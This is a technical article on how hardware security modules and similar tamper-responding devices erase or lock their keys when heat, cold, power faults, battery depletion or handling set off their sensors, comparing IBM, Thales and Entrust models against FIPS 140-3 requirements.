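# Accidental triggering of tamper sensors by temperature, vibration, power loss and battery depletion

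## How tamper-responding hardware works and what counts as an accidental trigger

Tamper-responding hardware erases its secrets or stops working when its sensors detect a possible physical attack. The best-known example is the hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them inside a protected boundary. Payment terminals work on the same principle. Because the sensors measure physical quantities such as temperature and voltage, heat, cold, a hard knock, a power cut or a flat battery can trigger them without an attack. Researchers have proposed similar protection for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. These chips increasingly sit in dense, liquid-cooled racks, where pumps can fail, hoses can leak and power can dip accidentally.

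A hardware security module (HSM) keeps a key where no outside program can read it. A computer sends the HSM data to sign, and the HSM sends back only the signature. Certificate authorities, the organizations whose signatures let a browser trust a website, commonly keep their private keys this way, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*. Financial firms protect PINs and keys with related devices because PIN pads and similar equipment now stand in places that are not secure (ISO, 2016). ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and numbers, uses HSMs to hold the signing key for the root of the domain name system, and every computer that validates those names relies on that key (ICANN, *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement*).

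The theft of a key can go unnoticed because the thief takes a copy and the owner's original keeps working. Signatures forged with the copy pass every check. Passwords offer little protection once an attacker can drill through the device's case and probe its memory. Zeroization guards against this by deliberately erasing keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them from the device.

### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

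Four terms for physical protection are easily confused. Tamper resistance makes an attack harder, as a safe's thick steel door does. Tamper evidence leaves a trace that someone can find later, like the button on a jam-jar lid that pops up after the first opening. Tamper detection registers an attack while it is happening, as a burglar alarm's magnetic window contact does. Tamper response is the automatic action that follows detection, such as a bank's dye pack bursting after a robbery and staining the notes so that they are hard to spend.

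The HSM maker Entrust sells products that cover all four. According to Entrust's *Physical Security*, its small nShield Edge has a block of epoxy around the circuitry (resistance) and a security seal on the case (evidence). The larger nShield Connect adds switches under the lid (detection). If someone opens the lid, the unit stops its cryptographic work and resets to its factory state (response).

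Accidental erasure is possible only when a circuit goes from detection to response without a person's decision. Epoxy cannot raise a false alarm, and if a seal tears in shipping, a person inspects it and decides what to do. Seals are still useful on devices that erase themselves. NIST (2009), the US standards institute, wrote in a draft of its HSM standard that detection and response are no substitute for tamper evidence. After a device has wiped itself, somebody has to work out why, and an intact seal is one of the few clues.

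### What the sensors read

Each kind of sensor reads one physical quantity, and each reading has innocent causes as well as hostile ones.

| Sensor | What it reads | Attack it is there to catch | Innocent cause of the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper mesh | Continuity or resistance of fine conductors around the device | Drilling, cutting or dissolving the casing | Bending that cracks a conductor; moisture that bridges two |
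| Lid switch | Position of a contact, or strength of a magnet's field | Opening the cover | A lid that shifts after a knock; a repair nobody planned for |
| Temperature sensor | Heat at one point on the board | Chilling memory so that its contents linger; heating a chip to cause errors | A failed fan; a cold truck |
| Voltage sensor | Supply voltage | Brief dips or spikes that make a processor skip a check | A surge; a worn power supply |
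| Battery monitor | Voltage of the backup battery | Cutting the power that keeps the other sensors alive | Age; long storage |
| Motion sensor | Acceleration, or reflected sound or radiation | Carrying the device off; reaching inside it | Transport; machinery nearby |
| Light sensor | Brightness inside a dark casing | Opening or piercing the case | A crack in the case; a technician's lamp |

NIST described a mesh that can be a flexible plastic sheet, printed with a winding conductor and wrapped around the electronics. The same draft listed microswitches and magnetic switches for covers, and ultrasonic, infrared and microwave detectors for motion. Entrust adds sensor failure, which is not in the table. Its nShield Solo XC and nShield 5s HSMs treat a broken sensor as a tamper event. This makes sense because an attacker might begin by disabling the sensors, but it means that a worn-out sensor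 can also cause keys to be erased.

These sensors cannot distinguish an attack from an accident. A temperature sensor gives the same reading whether an attacker has aimed a heat gun at the case or the building's air conditioning has stopped. The draft covered both cases, referring to fluctuations "accidental or induced". It also argued that electronics outside their normal range can behave erratically, which can expose a secret even if nobody planned it. A designer who could tell a failed air conditioner from a heat gun would therefore still have a reason to stop the device.

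A designer can prevent some accidental triggers by leaving a sensor out. Entrust tells owners of the nShield Connect that movement, vibration and the replacement of a fan tray or power supply do not activate its tamper detection. Vibration therefore cannot trigger the unit accidentally, but the unit also will not react if someone carries it away.

### What the standards require at Levels 3 and 4

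The main standard in North America is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3. It takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790 (2012), which sets four security levels for settings that range from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. Levels 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for accidental triggers, because their rules cover temperature, voltage and automatic erasure.

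A manufacturer can meet the temperature and voltage rules in two ways. Environmental failure protection (EFP) uses circuits inside the module to measure both quantities continuously and act when either leaves the normal range. With environmental failure testing (EFT), the module has no such circuits, and testers expose it to extremes to confirm that its secrets stay protected as it fails. The 2009 draft set the test temperatures from −100 °C to +200 °C, with testing to stop as soon as the module shut down, erased its secrets or broke. According to ICANN's comparison of the levels, a Level 3 module needs either EFP or EFT, while a Level 4 module must have EFP and must also withstand fault injection, in which an attacker deliberately causes errors to extract secrets.

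Neither level requires a module that gets too hot to erase its keys. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), which testing laboratories work from, says that when temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, the EFP circuits must either shut the module down to prevent further operation or immediately zeroize all unprotected "sensitive security parameters". These are keys, passwords and similar data that the module holds unencrypted. A Level 3 module that goes through EFT is also allowed to keep working normally, and it may have no temperature sensor to trigger.

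The rules for covers and casings are stricter. According to ICANN's summary, Level 3 requires removable covers and doors to have circuitry that responds to tampering by zeroizing. Level 4 extends detection and zeroization to the whole multi-chip module. A manufacturer can let a failed fan lead to a shutdown and restart, but if a drop breaks the mesh of a Level 4 module, the circuit must treat the break as an intrusion and zeroize.

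Buyers can check a validated module's security policy to find out whether the module shuts down or zeroizes. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) Security Policy Requirements* (Hawes, Calis and Crombie, 2023) requires the policy to state this from physical Level 3 upward, along with the temperature range the module met.

These rules are changing. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) is the third edition of ISO/IEC 19790. It replaces the 2012 text that FIPS 140-3 is based on, but keeps separate clauses for protection features and for testing. In the United States, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance titled "Environmental Testing", dated 20 November 2026, so laboratories may now interpret the 2020 wording somewhat differently.

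Many HSMs in service hold certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, which allowed either EFP or EFT at Level 4. Those certificates are no longer active. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 21 September 2026 as their last active day (the schedule on the same page has 22 September), after which they go to a Historical List. NIST's validation program still supports buying and using the listed modules for existing systems, but NIST allowed them for new systems only until the September date. The older designs will therefore remain in use for years, and much of the documented experience with accidental erasure comes from hardware of that generation.

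### What counts as accidental, and what it costs

An accidental trigger is a tamper response caused by an environmental event, a fault or a handling error rather than an attack. If an overheated processor slows down or crashes without a tamper response, that is an ordinary failure, not an accidental trigger. A saboteur who heats an HSM to wipe it has carried out an attack, even though no key leaves the device. A tamper response does count as accidental if a technician sets it off by opening a lid without knowing about the switch underneath, because that is a handling error.

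Battery-backed memory holds secrets only while it has power, so a dead battery can erase them. It makes sense to count this as an accidental trigger even though no sensor is involved, since the designer chose that memory because it loses its contents when the power is cut.

Manufacturers put much of the responsibility for avoiding such events on the owner. Thales' *Tamper Protection*, the guidance for another widely used line of HSMs, makes it the owner's job to protect the unit from extremes of temperature, humidity, dust, vibration and shock. Thales does not normally publish operating limits for vibration and shock, because it expects the HSM to sit in an office or data center and assumes that conditions will be rougher during shipping. That assumption is reasonable for a quiet, air-conditioned room, but a designer who uses the same sensors somewhere harsher has to check it again.

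The mildest outcome of an accidental trigger is a temporary halt. Engineers call this a soft tamper. The device resets or stops, but its secrets survive. Sometimes it restarts by itself once conditions return to normal. In other cases it enters a lockout and stays out of service until an authorized person clears the lockout or somebody replaces the device. Thales' HSMs, for example, lock after a tamper event until the appropriate authority clears the event or resets the HSM. The resulting downtime includes the time it takes to get the right person to the machine.

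A hard tamper is an event that makes the device erase its secrets. An owner with a backup can restore the keys, but the process is usually not simple. After an nShield Connect has reset itself, Entrust requires a quorum of the administrator card set to restore the key data, and the owner normally distributes these smart cards among several people. ICANN backs up its root key to separate HSMs built for backup, and even ordinary work with the key requires at least three of the seven officers at a site. In a setup like that, travel and scheduling may be a greater burden during recovery than the hardware.

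The worst outcome is permanent loss of the device. This can happen when the erasure includes the device key, a secret installed at the factory that the device uses to prove it is genuine and untampered. The owner cannot keep a spare, because anyone with a copy could build an impostor that passes the same check. A device can also be lost because of the procedure that follows a tamper event, even if its electronics still work. When a Solo XC or nShield 5s registers a tamper event, it erases its unprotected secrets, enters an error state and flashes a code for the cause. If staff trace the event to a cause they judge harmless, such as a voltage spike, they may restart the unit if their security policy allows it. If they cannot find the cause, Entrust instructs them to treat the HSM as compromised and have it destroyed.

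### Why designers accept false responses

A missed attack exposes the secret, and nobody can make a secret unexposed. A false response costs availability, which money and time can usually restore. A little arithmetic shows how far this tilts the choice. Let *p* be the probability that a given sensor reading comes from an attack, *S* the loss if the secret gets out, and *A* the loss from a response, whether or not it was needed. Ignoring the reading costs *pS* on average, and responding costs *A*. Responding is the cheaper policy whenever

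*p* > *A* / *S*.

If a leaked key would do a thousand times as much harm as an outage, the device should erase its keys whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. A designer could then accept 99 false erasures for every real attack, since that ratio means a 1% chance of attack, ten times the threshold.

However, the conclusion depends heavily on *A*. Good backups make *A* small and justify a very sensitive trigger. If the response ruins expensive equipment that nobody can restore, *A* is larger, and a sensor setting that suits a bank's HSM becomes hard to defend.

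ICANN weighed this when it chose a new HSM. Its old modules, the Keyper PLUS, had Level 4 certificates, but the manufacturer stopped making them. One criterion for the replacement was that it keep its key during long periods of storage without external power. ICANN chose a Thales module that was awaiting Level 3 certification. By ICANN's reading, Level 4 adds active monitoring that works even while the HSM is switched off. That monitoring needs constant power, and a long-life battery can become a single point of failure. ICANN also reasoned that its staff would respond the same way at either level if intruders reached the HSMs, so the extra sensors would change little. This argument is persuasive for a key kept in a safe inside a controlled facility, but it would be weak for a payment terminal on a shop counter, where the sensors are the only protection for much of the day.

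## What happens between a sensor reading and an erased key

A tamper-responding device needs only a few small circuits to turn a sensor reading into an erased key. The designer's settings for those circuits determine whether an overheated HSM needs a restart, a restore from backup or a replacement. IBM, Thales and Entrust publish enough about their HSMs for readers to follow most of the process, and the same accident has quite different results in each company's devices.

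### From the sensor to the restart

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a voltage. A circuit called a comparator switches its output when that voltage crosses a fixed reference voltage. Sensors and comparators vary slightly between units, so manufacturers state a tolerance. With a limit of 90 °C ± 2 °C, one card may trip at 88 °C and another at 92 °C.

Some designs add a filter, which delays the alarm until the reading has lasted for a set time. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* describes one in the company's Luna HSMs, which give a high-temperature warning only after five minutes at 75 °C or above. A short delay does little harm to a warning, but it could stop an erase circuit from responding to an attack. An attacker's voltage spike may last far less than a thousandth of a second, so a filter slow enough to screen out every power surge would also screen out the spike.

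Next, a memory element called a latch records the alarm and keeps it after the reading returns to normal. A Luna's tamper chip latches the time and type of a hard tamper. Without a latch, an attacker could heat the card, let it cool and leave no sign. But the latch also keeps accidental alarms. A battery on the card powers the tamper detection while the HSM is off, so a card that froze in a delivery van can report the event days later in a warm server room.

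The security policy for the same module (Thales, 2024) states that the module monitors temperature and voltage only when powered on. The two documents may describe different limits. The policy lists only the narrow range from −2 °C to 80 °C, and on battery power the module may monitor only the wider limits of −40 °C and 88 °C. It is safer to assume that cold can trigger a Luna stored somewhere unheated.

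The erase circuit has to finish before an attacker can interrupt it. An HSM may hold thousands of keys, too many to overwrite in an instant, so designers usually encrypt them all under one master key and erase only that. A Luna's master key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long and sits in battery-backed memory built for fast erasure. IBM's security policy for its 4769 card (2021) describes a dedicated memory chip of the same kind, which the card clears in less than a millisecond, too quickly for an administrator to step in. The process also doesn't wait for the main software, and a Luna's hardware keeps monitoring for tampers even after an error has stopped the firmware.

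Once the device restarts, its start-up software checks what the latch recorded and which secrets are left. On a Luna HSM, a tamper event resets the card's connection to the host computer, so the administrator at first sees only that the card is missing. According to Thales' *Security in Operation*, the HSM cannot report the cause until someone reboots it. The status command then shows only the latest event. If a cooling failure set off several, the administrator needs a separate diagnostic tool to see the others.

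### IBM 4769: an accident can end the card's life

The IBM 4769 is an HSM on a plug-in server card, certified to Level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard. IBM's security policy lists the exact limits.

| What the card monitors | Soft tamper: card resets, secrets survive | Hard tamper: card erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature | Above 83 °C (± 2 °C) | Above 90 °C (± 2 °C) |
| Low temperature | Below 0 °C (± 2 °C) | Below −38 °C (± 3 °C) |
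| 5 V supply, too high | Above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V (± 0.01 V) |
| 5 V supply, too low | Below 4.76 V | None |
| 3.3 V supply, too high | None | Above 4.2 V |
| Battery, too high | None | Above 4.2 V |
| Battery, too low | None; a warning comes first | Below 2.4 V |
| Tamper mesh | None | Any broken or shorted conductor |
| Commands and settings | Reset from the host computer | Attempt to change the tamper controller's configuration |

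During a soft tamper, the card stays in reset for as long as the condition lasts. An ordinary reset from the host computer also counts as a soft tamper. A sagging 5 V supply never causes more than a soft tamper, so a dip in the server's power does not erase any keys as long as the battery is good.

The mesh and the battery have no such middle stage. If bending cracks a single conductor in the mesh, the card goes straight from normal operation to erasure. A low battery does trigger a warning first, at 2.75 V according to the card's installation manual (IBM, 2021). The manual lists the battery as dead below 2.0 V, but the security policy sets the hard tamper at 2.4 V. The higher figure is the safer one for an owner to plan around, since a card that trips at 2.4 V will be lost long before the battery reaches 2.0 V.

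The policy also mentions temperature changing too fast as a cause, but it gives no rate and leaves this cause out of its list of limits. A card might therefore erase its secrets after a sudden change even if its temperature stayed between −38 °C and 90 °C.

A hard tamper is permanent because the erased secrets include the device key. On the 4769, this is the private half of a key pair unique to the card, which IBM certifies through a chain of certificates leading back to its root key. The start-up program cannot finish without the secrets in the fast-erase memory, so the card never works again, even if every chip is undamaged and the battery is replaced or the fan repaired afterward.

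IBM warns in the manual that setting off any tamper sensor, "by tampering or accident", leads to erasure with no possibility of recovery. Under the security policy, however, a soft tamper does not erase the secrets. The policy is the better guide to what the circuits do, but it is reasonable to treat the card as carefully as the manual's warning implies.

Tolerances matter most near the limits of the allowed temperature range. IBM allows shipping at temperatures down to −34 °C. The hard limit is nominally −38 °C, but with a tolerance of 3 °C some cards could trip at −35 °C, just one degree below the allowed minimum.

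### Thales Luna: the owner chooses how much to lose

On a Luna HSM, the owner controls much of the response through two policies. Policy 40, "Decommission on Tamper", is off by default. If it is on, a tamper event deletes the user roles and the partitions, which are separate areas for the keys of different applications. Policy 48, "Do Controlled Tamper Recovery", is on by default. It locks the HSM after a tamper event until the security officer, its chief administrator, logs in and clears the event. With the default settings, most accidental triggers lock the HSM without erasing its keys.

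An owner can also turn both policies off, so that a tamper event produces a warning and the partition data stays accessible. This would make most accidents harmless, but Thales recommends against it, since the data would also stay accessible after a real intrusion. With both policies on, the decommissioning also deletes the security officer's role. Nobody has to log in as that officer to clear the event, but the owner has to rebuild the partitions and restore their contents from backup.

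By default, the HSM halts and deactivates its partitions when the chassis is opened, the card is removed, or the temperature or voltage goes out of range. On models that use physical login keys, deactivation erases the stored login data that lets applications keep working without the key holders present, so the key holders have to log in again. If policy 40 is on, the HSM also decommissions itself. For mild deviations in temperature or voltage, the HSM only logs a warning, which clears once conditions return to normal.

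A removed or depleted battery decommissions the HSM regardless of how policy 40 is set. The likely reason is that the key that encrypts the HSM's contents is stored in battery-backed memory, which no software setting can preserve without power. The firmware checks the battery every hour, gives a warning below 2.75 V and halts below 2.5 V. An owner who acts on the warning can avoid the loss, but one who ignores it will need a backup even with the mildest settings.

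An overheated Luna HSM can usually recover without a backup because it has two separate layers of encryption, whose keys Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* calls the KEK and the MTK. The KEK encrypts nearly everything in the HSM, and if the HSM destroys it, only a backup can restore the contents. The MTK adds an independent layer for managing tamper events and shipping. A temperature, voltage or chassis tamper destroys only the MTK, so the contents are unavailable until the HSM recovers that key at the next reboot. Thales notes that this recovery may fail, in which case the owner has to restore from backup onto a new or remanufactured HSM.

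Decommissioning destroys the KEK. The network model, which houses the card in its own appliance, has a button on the back for decommissioning, according to that model's edition of Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions*. With the factory settings, three failed logins by the security officer also destroy the KEK, so they do more damage to a Luna than an overheated server room does.

Maintenance can also set off a tamper response. Thales counts interference with a Luna's cover or fans as a chassis tamper. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* describes another of its appliances, whose built-in HSM cut off all communication when the fan bay was opened. An alarm followed within 30 seconds. After five minutes without contact, the appliance restarted to clear sensitive data from its memory. It could not recover without an administrator, so a technician who opened the bay to prevent overheating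 could cause an outage.

### Entrust nShield: an unexplained trigger counts as an attack

After a tamper event, Entrust's nShield Solo XC and nShield 5s erase their unencrypted secrets, but application keys can survive because the owner also has encrypted copies outside the module. Entrust's *Security Incident and Response* describes encrypted key files on the host computer, on a file server and in backups. Anyone with these files and enough of the administrator smart cards can load the keys into another nShield. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* gives the same method for a network model after its factory reset. An accidental erasure is therefore fairly easy to repair, as long as the files and cards are safe. A thief who steals both can also use the keys without the original HSM.

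The Solo XC reports the cause of a tamper event with a light that flashes SOS in Morse code, then an error code. Entrust's *Morse code error messages* lists TT for a hard temperature tamper, VV for a hard voltage tamper, T and V for the soft versions, and B for a battery below 2.5 V. Entrust's *HSM status and error codes* lists more specific codes for the nShield 5s, with separate ones for the battery, ten internal supply voltages and the temperatures of three components. Staff can also read the nShield 5s codes remotely.

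The letter T has two meanings. In the general list of errors, it means that the module has become too hot, and the advice is to restart the host computer and improve the cooling. In the Solo XC's tamper list, it means a soft temperature tamper, and the advice is to contact support. The lists show the light pattern as a dash for ordinary overheating and a dot for the tamper. A technician who confuses the two could restart a module that Entrust wants to investigate first.

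The code gives the type of event but not who or what caused it. Entrust leaves the owner to find the cause, and an HSM whose trigger nobody can explain counts as compromised. Even if the explanation is harmless, a restart works only once the cause is gone, because otherwise the HSM registers the tamper again. The owner may therefore need the building's temperature records, power logs and camera footage to decide whether an undamaged HSM is returned to service or shredded.

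IBM also recommends comparing a reported tamper with other logs, but a 4769 cannot be saved after a hard tamper, whatever the comparison shows. For a Solo XC, the comparison can save the card, although Entrust's instructions conflict. On its page of Morse codes, Entrust requires owners to destroy or return any Solo XC that shows a tamper code, but its guides to physical security and security incidents both allow recovery. The strict instruction may be older, or it may be meant only for hard tampers, since the page introduces the codes as signs of a hard tamper and then includes the soft ones. An owner would do well to get a decision from Entrust before restarting anything.

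Battery failure on the Solo XC can instead leave the secrets unerased. The module can respond to the loss of its battery only when mains power next comes on. It then erases the secrets and flashes the low-battery code. If the security processor is too badly damaged to start, the secrets remain. Entrust therefore tells owners to watch for the code and to physically destroy the module if it does not appear.

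### The same overheating in three HSMs

Suppose the fans in a server fail. The temperature inside its HSM climbs to 85 °C, stays there for ten minutes and then rises to 92 °C before a technician gets the fans running again. Thales points out that the components heat one another, so a card can be far hotter than the air around the server.

The IBM card's soft limit is 83 °C ± 2 °C, so any card within tolerance has reset and stopped working by 85 °C, with its secrets intact. If the technician repaired the fans at this point, the card would come out of reset as it cooled, and the owner would have lost only some working time. The reset may help with the cooling, because an idle processor produces less heat. But the card draws at most about 23 W, so the effect is small if most of the heat comes from the rest of the server.

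The hard limit is 90 °C ± 2 °C, so some cards will erase their secrets at 88 °C, and every card within tolerance will do so by 92 °C. The fans then restart and the temperature drops, but the card is permanently unusable. The owner has to buy a new one and load its keys from a backup. The nominal soft and hard limits are seven degrees apart, but in the worst case within tolerance, a card resets at 85 °C and erases its secrets at 88 °C, which leaves only three degrees in which to repair the fans.

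The Luna warns earlier, at 75 °C. It goes into reset at 80 °C and remains in reset at 85 °C. If the temperature then fell, an administrator would have to enter a restart command before the card returned to work, with its keys intact.

Above 88 °C, the Luna registers a hard tamper. It erases its temporary memory and the stored login data, and the tamper chip latches the event. The card then stays in reset until it has cooled below 80 °C. With the factory settings, the card keeps its keys. An administrator restarts the HSM, the security officer clears the tamper, and the key holders log in again. If the owner has turned on policy 40, the card also erases the data needed to decrypt its keys, and the owner has to restore the keys from a backup.

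Thales also describes a harsher outcome, in which the start-up software erases nearly all of the card's permanent storage and reports the HSM as "permanently tampered". The page does not specify which cards this applies to, but its list of alarms marks several of the firmware's hard-tamper messages "L3 only", which suggests that Level 3 cards can recover and that the permanent version belongs to cards built for a higher level. A buyer should ask Thales which version a particular card has, because this determines whether an HSM that reaches 92 °C can be restored in an afternoon or is permanently unusable.

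Entrust's list of codes for the nShield Solo XC includes a soft and a hard temperature tamper but gives no temperatures, so it is unclear which of them 85 °C or 92 °C would trigger. Entrust doesn't distinguish between them when describing the response. When the module detects an abnormal temperature, it erases its unprotected secrets, stops accepting commands and flashes its code. If a technician finds the dead fans, the tamper has a harmless explanation, and the guide to physical security allows the module back into service if the owner's security policy permits it. If somebody replaces the fans without recording it, the investigators may find a working server, a cool room and no cause for the tamper, in which case Entrust's rule would require the module's destruction.

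## Heat and cold

An erasure works only if the memory loses its contents and the circuits that clear it are still running. Extreme cold can preserve the memory's contents and stop the circuits, and extreme heat can also stop the circuits. HSMs therefore monitor temperature, even though it often causes false alarms. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020), a draft chapter of a security engineering textbook, ranks temperature as the worst source of them, ahead of vibration, power transients and electromagnetic interference.

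### Data retention in cold memory

Security hardware typically keeps its keys in battery-backed static RAM, and the simplest way to erase them is to cut the power. Each bit then depends on a small electric charge, which drains through the surrounding transistors more slowly in the cold. The erasure fails if the data lasts long enough for an attacker to open the case and reconnect the power.

In the 1980s, engineers found that static RAM began to hold data for longer after losing power at about −20 °C, and some designers then treated any lower temperature as tampering. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, tested whether that threshold still made sense. He filled each of eight chips made between 1987 and 2000 with all ones or all zeros, switched off the power for a set time and counted the surviving bits. At room temperature, retention times ran from 12 milliseconds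 to 3.5 seconds when he connected the chip's power pin to ground, and up to 13 seconds when he left it unconnected. Several chips held data for dangerously long at temperatures above −20 °C. Others kept 80% of their data for a minute only at −50 °C or below.

The percentage matters because an attacker can repair a slightly damaged key by trial and error. If 90% of a 128-bit key survives, about 13 bits are wrong, and there are roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ combinations of wrong bits. Skorobogatov calculated that 10,000 computers, each trying a billion keys a second, could try them all in six hours. If only 80% survives, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁶ combinations, and the same computers would need about 800,000 years. A designer who erases keys by cutting the power must therefore ensure that at least a fifth of the bits change before anyone can restore power.

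Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, found the same effect in the memory built into a microcontroller. They stored a small black-and-white picture and cut the power. At room temperature the picture began to degrade after about 14 milliseconds and was gone after 45. At −25 °C it was still almost perfect after 600 milliseconds. Their explanation is that the retention time *t* depends on temperature roughly as

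*t* ∝ *C* × *V* × exp(*E* / *kT*),

where *C* is the capacitance that stores the bit, *V* is the supply voltage, *E* is an energy that depends on the transistor's design, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Under this formula, retention lengthens with every degree of cooling, and nothing special happens at −20 °C. The old threshold was a rule of thumb for one generation of chips.

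It is less clear whether newer chips are safer. Hoque and colleagues compared three chips from one manufacturer and found that the one with the smallest transistors lost its data fastest, but three chips are too few to settle the question. Anderson's impression is that retention has instead grown as transistors have shrunk, and one pair of chips in Skorobogatov's sample fits that view. Chipmakers do not control retention time, and Anderson warns that a product may therefore pass a test with one make of memory chip and fail it with the same make a year later.

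### How designers choose the limits

The cold limits on current HSMs are well below −20 °C: −38 °C on the IBM 4769 and −40 °C on a Thales Luna. According to IBM's security policy, the 4769 actively clears its memory, so the erasure does not depend on the charge draining away. If the card only cut the power to its memory, Skorobogatov's results would make such a low limit look unsafe. Given the active erasure, the main purpose of the cold limit is probably to start erasing while the circuits can still finish. *Secure processor for extreme outdoor temperature conditions* (Ahmadi, 2013), a patent assigned to the chipmaker Maxim Integrated, describes what happens otherwise. At some low temperature the tamper electronics stop working, but the keys remain in memory.

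Overheated circuits can make errors that expose a secret, or break down before they can erase anything. Retention is not a concern at high temperatures, because warmth makes the charge drain faster. *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor* (Weingart, 1999) shows how IBM dealt with overheating in a predecessor of the 4769. The card reset if the temperature left the operating range, and registered a tamper if it reached a range that could damage the card. The 4769's soft and hard limits follow the same pattern more than 20 years later.

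Tamper protection can also make overheating more likely. Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues (2001) report in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* that the card's sealed package made heat difficult to remove, which limited how fast the components inside could run. Cooling vents would help but would also give an attacker a way in.

### Air, board and chip temperature

The temperatures in an HSM's documentation can refer to the room, the air inside the module or a component on the board. Thales tests its Luna HSMs for use in rooms or server enclosures at 0 °C to 50 °C. The Luna's much higher warning and tamper limits apply inside the card. Thales describes the difference as a buffer that lets the system briefly exceed normal conditions and recover. Entrust's *Maintenance of nShield Hardware* covers the air temperature inside the module. Owners can read it with a software tool and compare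 it with an expected range to check that the airflow is adequate.

IBM allows the 4769 to operate between 5 °C and 40 °C and requires airflow of at least 300 feet per minute (about 1.5 meters per second) over the secure module. A card behind a blocked vent can therefore overheat even in a cool room.

Suppose the sensor in a busy 4769 reads 60 °C when the surrounding air is at 25 °C. If the room's cooling fails but the fans keep running, the sensor stays about 35 degrees hotter than the air. Some cards within tolerance reset at 81 °C, which they would reach when the air got to 46 °C. If a fan fails instead, the difference grows, and the card can reach 81 °C in a room that stays at 25 °C. A wall thermometer would reveal the cooling failure but not the fan failure.

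A card without power produces no heat, so after some hours it is about the same temperature as the air around it. This makes its shipping and storage limits easier to compare with its trip points.

### Absolute limits, rate limits and hysteresis

An absolute limit trips at a fixed temperature, give or take the sensor's tolerance. That tolerance is two or three degrees on the 4769 but ten degrees either way in Ahmadi's example, where a circuit set to erase the keys at −30 °C might do so at −20 °C.

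A rate limit restricts how fast the temperature may change. Ahmadi's circuit erases the keys if the temperature falls faster than a set rate for a set length of time. This detects an attacker who cools the device suddenly. One who cools it slowly will still reach the absolute limit. Carrying a warm card out into the cold could trigger the rate limit by accident. A bare card that goes from a 20 °C room to a −20 °C loading dock stays far above the 4769's cold limit, but its temperature drops quickly at first. Winter air cools a card much more slowly than deliberate chilling can, so a designer should be able to choose a rate that tolerates the loading dock. IBM publishes no rate for the 4769, so its owners cannot check whether it does, and would do best to let a card warm up or cool down in its packaging.

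Hysteresis means triggering a response at one temperature and ending it at another. Without it, a reading that hovers around a limit could make a device stop and start repeatedly. A Luna has an eight-degree gap between its hard limit and the temperature at which it leaves reset. Its soft limit has no such gap, but an administrator must restart the device, which also prevents rapid cycling. Ahmadi suggests hysteresis around every threshold. Hysteresis cannot prevent an accidental erasure, though, because the keys are erased the first time the reading crosses the hard limit.

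A warning at a lower temperature can help if it comes early enough. The Luna's soft limit is only five degrees above its warning temperature, and the hardware warning has a five-minute delay, so a card that heats by more than one degree a minute will go into reset before the warning arrives. The firmware also checks the temperature, but Thales gives the interval as two minutes in one place and an hour in another.

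### Shipping and storage margins

IBM sets separate temperature ranges for operating, storing and shipping a 4769. The margins below are the differences between the ends of each range and the nominal hard limits of −38 °C and 90 °C. In the worst case, the sensor's tolerance narrows those limits to −35 °C and 88 °C.

| Condition | Allowed temperature | Margin before cold erases the secrets | Margin before heat erases the secrets |
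|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 5 °C to 40 °C | 43 °C (worst case 40 °C) | 50 °C (worst case 48 °C), less the card's own heating |
| Storage | 1 °C to 60 °C | 39 °C (worst case 36 °C) | 30 °C (worst case 28 °C) |
| Shipping | −34 °C to 60 °C | 4 °C (worst case 1 °C) | 30 °C (worst case 28 °C) |

IBM's storage range is cautious. A card in an unheated storeroom at −10 °C would be outside that range, but it would have to cool by at least another 25 °C before erasing its secrets. IBM does not explain why the minimum temperature is so much higher for storage than for shipping. One likely reason is that shipping is brief and the card travels in protective packaging.

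That packaging consists of a cardboard box, foam, a bag of desiccant, an antistatic bag and bags of isothermal gel. IBM recommends saving it for later shipments. The gel protects the card by releasing stored heat, so it has to spend some time at room temperature first. Gel straight from a freezing warehouse would keep the card cold.

The gel only slows the cooling. Suppose a parcel at 20 °C goes into a cargo hold at −40 °C, and the temperature difference between the card and the hold halves every three hours. The card would reach −35 °C after about 11 hours. If poorer packaging let the difference halve every 30 minutes, the card would reach that temperature in less than two hours. These halving times are illustrative because IBM does not state how long its packaging protects a card. Slower cooling also makes the card less likely to exceed a rate limit.

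IBM recommends the same packing for people who travel with a card and might expose it to extreme temperatures, such as in an airplane's cargo hold or a parked vehicle. It adds that following the guidelines does not guarantee that the card or its data will arrive unharmed.

Anderson writes that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and concludes that a device that destroys itself when frozen cannot travel reliably through normal distribution channels. A hold at −40 °C would be six degrees below IBM's shipping minimum and at the Luna's hard limit. A 4769 that cooled to that temperature would erase its secrets unless its sensor's trigger point was near the bottom of the tolerance range, which extends to −41 °C.

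However, Anderson gives no measurements to support the figure, and it describes how cold a hold can get rather than how cold it usually is. A well-packed card may also stay warmer than the hold for the whole flight. IBM's warning about parked vehicles includes no temperatures, so it is little help in estimating the risk in road freight. A temperature logger inside the parcel would give much better evidence and cost little compared with an HSM. If the card arrived dead, the owner could check the log to see whether cold was a plausible cause.

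### Reported trips and vendors' warnings

There is very little public evidence of temperature actually triggering tamper sensors. The closest thing to a field report is a remark by Anderson about buying cryptographic modules on eBay and finding that they did not work when they arrived. The remark comes directly after the point about cold aircraft holds, which implies that cold was responsible. But Anderson gives no dates, numbers or diagnosis. A flat battery or a seller erasing the modules before posting them could have had the same result.

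Dated reports that name temperature as the cause of an accidental trigger are hard to find in vendors' advisories and certificate authorities' incident reports. Accounts of a room's cooling failure tripping an HSM are also hard to find.

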